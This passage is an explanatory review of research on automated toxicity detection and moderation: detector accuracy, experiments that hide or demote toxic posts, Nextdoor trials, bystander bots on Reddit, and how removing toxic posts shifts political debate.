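Because *HateDay* is a random sample of one day's posts, hateful tweets are about as rare in it as they were on Twitter. It covers eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and, for English, tweets from four countries (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). The detectors did especially badly in non-European languages. They also had trouble telling hateful tweets from merely offensive ones. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective did better than the academic models but still very poorly.

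*HateDay* concludes that platforms could catch most hate speech only with a lot of human review. To see roughly why, suppose people write a million posts a day, 1% of them are hateful, and a moderator needs 20 seconds to check each flagged post.

| Detector | Hateful posts caught | Posts to read | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 8,000 | 57,500 | 319 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 1% | 6,000 | 15,900 | 88 |

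The first detector catches 2,000 more hateful posts than the second, but moderators have to read 41,600 more posts to find them, or about 21 for each extra hateful post.

Platforms could publish such figures for their own traffic. Citing 2021 research, *HateDay* notes that platforms' transparency reports leave out detailed accuracy figures. The European Union's Digital Services Act has since required platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation.

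A platform's error rate is hard to interpret unless the platform explains how it was calculated. Suppose a platform automatically removes 10,000 posts, reviews 1,000 of them on appeal and restores 300. It could report an error rate of 3%, even though 30% of the removals it reviewed were wrong. Neither figure counts the toxic posts that the system missed.

### Hiding toxic posts from people's feeds

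Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested what happens when people see fewer toxic posts. In July 2022, they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension, and randomly assigned 391 to a treatment group and 351 to a control group. For two weeks, the extension only recorded what people saw and did. For the next six weeks, it also hid from the treatment group any post, comment or reply on Facebook, Twitter or YouTube with a toxicity score above 0.3. The scores came mostly from Detoxify.

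The recruitment materials did not mention toxicity. The extension hid 6.6% of the content that the three platforms offered to the treatment group, usually within half a second, and this reduced the average toxicity of what the group saw by 73%. It worked only in desktop browsers, so people still saw toxic posts on their phones.

Hiding a toxic post can also hide harmless ones. When a toxic reply was part of a Twitter thread, the extension hid all the replies after it, because they would not make sense without it. In the fishing quota example, hiding Cem's first insult would also hide Ana's polite suggestion that he read the article.

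The researchers estimated the effect by comparing how much each group changed:

effect = (treatment group after − treatment group before) − (control group after − control group before).

The control group's change accounts for anything that affected everybody, such as a busy week of news. The percentages in the table are relative to each outcome's average.

| Daily outcome | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
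| Active time | −1.3 minutes (9%) | −0.4 minutes, not significant |
| Posts and comments offered | −16.5 (23%) | +0.2, not significant |
| Advertisements offered | −2.3 (27%) | −0.6 (6%), borderline |
| Comment sections opened | −0.6 (24%) | −0.6 (13%) |
| Average toxicity of the person's own posts | −0.011 (30%) | −0.019 (25%) |

The counts of content and advertisements include items the extension hid, so they fell because people scrolled less, not simply because the extension removed items. On YouTube, active time fell by 0.6 minutes a day, or 7%.

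The results are clearer for Facebook than for Twitter, but the effect on time spent on Twitter could have been as large as on Facebook, because its margin of error runs from a fall of 2.3 minutes to a rise of 1.6. At the 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand Facebook advertisements, showing 2.3 fewer a day would reduce revenue by only about 65 cents per person over six weeks, but a platform with millions of users would notice a 27% fall in the advertisements it can show.

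The treatment group also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 related websites, mainly other social media, where the extension hid nothing. This increase was about as large as the drop in their time on Facebook and YouTube. A platform that hides toxic posts may therefore lose some of its users' time to competitors that don't.

People do not necessarily enjoy the posts that keep them on a site. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. But participants found a hateful post less entertaining than a similar harmless one, and there was some evidence that they wanted more money to read others like it. They did, however, find a post with swearing more entertaining than its harmless equivalent.

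The fall in the toxicity of people's own posts is the best evidence so far that toxicity spreads from one person to another. Shared topics could explain some of the toxic replies in Saveski and colleagues' archive, but this experiment randomly assigned who saw fewer toxic posts. People may have posted less toxic content only because they saw fewer insults to answer, so the result doesn't show that they became calmer.

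### Two trials on Nextdoor

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours who use their real names, tried something similar in two randomized trials, each with 100,000 members. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports almost no change in behaviour.

In the first experiment, in 2022, Nextdoor hid a comment only after a member had reported it and a model had predicted that volunteer moderators would remove it. Many people had already read the comments, so views of offensive comments fell by 12%. In the second, which began in November 2023, Perspective scored English posts and comments as soon as members wrote them. In the treatment group's newsfeed, Nextdoor hid those that scored 0.7 or more, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

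Neither trial found a significant change in how often people visited or how much they read or wrote. Grüning and Katsaros argue that the second trial rules out a weak intervention as the explanation. They think filtering that people can't see does not change users' behavior.

However, the filter was a weak intervention even though it removed 95% of offensive posts, because there were few to begin with. In the control group, about one in 1,700 viewed posts and one in 400 viewed comments were offensive. The filter therefore removed roughly 0.1% of what members would have seen, while the browser extension hid 6.6%. The average toxicity of the posts members viewed did not change significantly.

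The second trial could also have missed a useful reduction in offensive comments, even one of 25% to 30% like those on Facebook and Twitter. Members wrote an average of only 0.002 offensive comments each, so the margin of error for a difference between the groups is about a third of that average, even with 50,000 people in each group.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A site with little toxicity can probably hide it without losing visitors, but if one post in 15 is toxic, hiding those posts may lead visitors to spend less time on the site.

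### Reordering feeds

Platforms can also move toxic posts down the feed instead of hiding them. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, randomly assigned 9,386 American desktop users to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election. One alternative used Perspective to move up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity or reasoning, and move down posts that contained insults, identity attacks or moral outrage.

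Across all five alternatives, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. These averages are weak evidence about toxicity because they include alternatives that added news or replaced political posts. But they show that a less divisive feed does not necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform.

The researchers also measured how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards the other, and this gap narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The feed that moved toxic posts down reduced polarization by a statistically significant amount on its own, while the feed that only moved constructive posts up did not. This is weak evidence that demoting toxic posts caused the improvement, because two effects can be nearly the same size even if only one is significant. Jigsaw partly funded both feeds.

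### An unexpected effect on mental health

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* that people felt worse when they saw less abuse. They followed 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit, and hid posts and comments with a Perspective score above 0.33 from a randomly chosen group. After six weeks, that group's symptoms of anxiety and depression had risen by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the control group. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

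For one control group, the extension hid a similar share of posts at random. This had no effect on mental health, which rules out the explanation that people dislike having any posts disappear. The researchers suggest that loneliness is the cause, since it increased by 0.34 standard deviations in the treatment group. People can still learn what their friends are arguing about from a friend's rude post. Consistent with this, symptoms rose among people who mainly used Facebook or X but hardly at all among those who mainly used Reddit, where most people read posts by strangers.

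Allowing for the margin of error, the main result is between about 0.05 and 0.25 standard deviations, so the harm could be small. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being with a much larger sample, although only one of their five feeds demoted toxic posts. The 2022 feed experiment found no significant effect either, but only about half its participants answered the final survey. Another trial should repeat the test before platforms rely on the result. In the meantime, the researchers suggest that platforms could label toxic posts and let users decide whether to read them, or moderate posts from friends more lightly than those from influencers and institutions.

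### Bots that reply to insults

Hiding a post affects its readers, but its author may never know it was hidden. Grüning and Katsaros describe an earlier study of Facebook in which people whose comments were removed with a notice became less likely to write similar ones. Hiding comments without a notice had no significant effect. They also cite a large trial on Twitter in which asking people to reconsider an offensive reply before sending it reduced offensive tweets immediately and later.

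Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, tested public replies to people who posted personal insults on Reddit. Between November 2019 and April 2020, they used a fine-tuned BERT model to look for insults, and required each one to contain a form of "you" so that the bots would not answer remarks about somebody else. They randomly assigned the people who posted insults to receive either no response or a single reply from a bot.

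The bots chose at random from 35 replies that the researchers had written. Some expressed appreciation ("We appreciate your opinions, but not your aggressive language"). Others apologized for the argument, suggested a compromise, told people to stop fighting or included a humorous picture.

The results do not show that automated replies reduce the rate of insults among users in general, although the paper's abstract says they can do so effectively. People who received a reply were just as likely to insult someone in the following week as those who didn't. They posted an average of 1.22 insults, compared with 1.14 in the control group, and insults did not become a smaller share of their comments.

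The case for the bots rests on people who insulted others often. In the researchers' model, a reply multiplies the expected number of insults by

1.064 × 0.987<sup>*p*</sup>,

where *p* is the percentage of the person's comments in the previous month that were insults. The result is above 1 if *p* is below about 4.7, so the model predicts that a reply slightly increases insults from people who rarely post them. If *p* is 20, the result is 0.82, or 18% fewer insults.

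Hemphill and colleagues recommend replying with appreciation because it was the only approach that reduced both the number and the share of insults among frequent insulters. But it also seemed to make people more likely to post at least one insult. Only 269 people received an appreciative reply, and the researchers compared seven approaches on three outcomes, so some approaches would probably look successful by chance.

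Detection errors may have hidden a real effect. On a test set that was half insults, the BERT model had a precision of 88% and a recall of 60%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 8% of harmless comments. If 5% of comments on Reddit were insults, the same error rates would give a precision of only 28%. The extra rule about "you" would have removed some of these false alarms, but many people may still have been reprimanded for insults they never made. The researchers also used the detector to count later insults, so its errors affected both who was reprimanded and how the outcome was measured.

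### Warnings before an attack

In 2022, researchers tested ConvoWizard, a tool that warned people that a discussion was becoming tense before anyone had made a personal attack. Kim and colleagues report that users considered false alarms its most serious weakness, and that 62% named them as a common problem.

This percentage is a share of users, so it doesn't mean that 62% of the warnings were wrong. Even a fairly good forecaster would give most regular users at least one false warning. At Gemma2's false positive rate of about 34%, a person who took part in five civil discussions would have an 88% chance of getting one, if the errors were independent.

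Schluger and colleagues studied the same kind of forecast with moderators, also in 2022. Kim and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that forecasts could be useful in practice. A false alarm makes more work for a moderator, who has to read the whole discussion and keep watching it, than for a participant, who may only reread a draft. Where attacks are rare, moderators would spend most of their monitoring time on discussions that stay civil.

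### How removing toxic posts changes political debate

Suppose 100 people tweet about fishing quotas, 60 in favour and 40 against. Ten of the opponents include an insult, and none of the supporters do. If the platform removes the ten insulting tweets, the share of tweets against the quotas falls from 40% to 33%, even if the classifier makes no mistakes.

Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, measured this kind of distortion in five million political tweets from a representative sample of American accounts. A language model first turned each tweet into a vector, so that tweets with similar meanings had similar vectors. The researchers then removed the tweets that Perspective scored as toxic and compared the vectors before and after with the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If both are normal, it is

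D = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln( det Σ / √(det Σ₁ × det Σ₂) ),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average vectors before and after the removal, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, which describe how the vectors spread out, and Σ is the average of the two matrices. The first term grows when the average meaning shifts, and the second when the variety of meanings changes. Removing tweets at random changes neither, so the distance stays close to zero.

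For example, suppose each vector had one number, and these numbers had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If removing toxic tweets moved the average to 0.1 and reduced the variance to 0.9, the distance would be 0.0013 + 0.0007 = 0.0020.

Such a number is hard to interpret by itself, so Habibi and colleagues compared it with the effect of deleting whole topics from the 67 into which they had sorted the tweets. Removing tweets with a toxicity score above 0.8 distorted the discussion about as much as deleting four topics at random. This distortion was about 20% of the largest that removing the same number of tweets could cause. The removal also reduced the variety of meanings.

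Some distortion is unavoidable because insults carry meaning too, though losing them may do no harm. To separate this effect from the loss of subjects and opinions, the researchers removed information about toxicity from the vectors. Removing toxic tweets still distorted the discussion. Evidently some subjects come up more often in angry tweets and make up less of the discussion when a platform removes those tweets. Classifier errors may add to the effect, since Perspective tends to give higher toxicity scores to harmless posts that mention certain minorities.

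In the feed experiment on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, a language model sorted what people saw into 26 topics. Hiding toxic posts significantly changed the shares of only two, personal finance and films and television, and about one such change would be expected by chance. This seems to contradict Habibi and colleagues, but they looked specifically within political discussion. The feed analysis treated law, government and politics as a single topic, so it could not detect a change in which political subjects people saw.

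They also tested having a language model rewrite each toxic tweet, instead of removing it, to take out the abuse but keep the main point. In the example, the ten insulting tweets would stay as polite objections to the quotas, and the balance of opinion would still be 60 to 40. On the real tweets, rewriting reduced toxicity and distorted the discussion less than removal did. The distance between vectors doesn't measure whether people would accept a platform changing their words. A platform could avoid that problem by suggesting the new wording to authors before they post, much as Twitter asked people to reconsider offensive replies.
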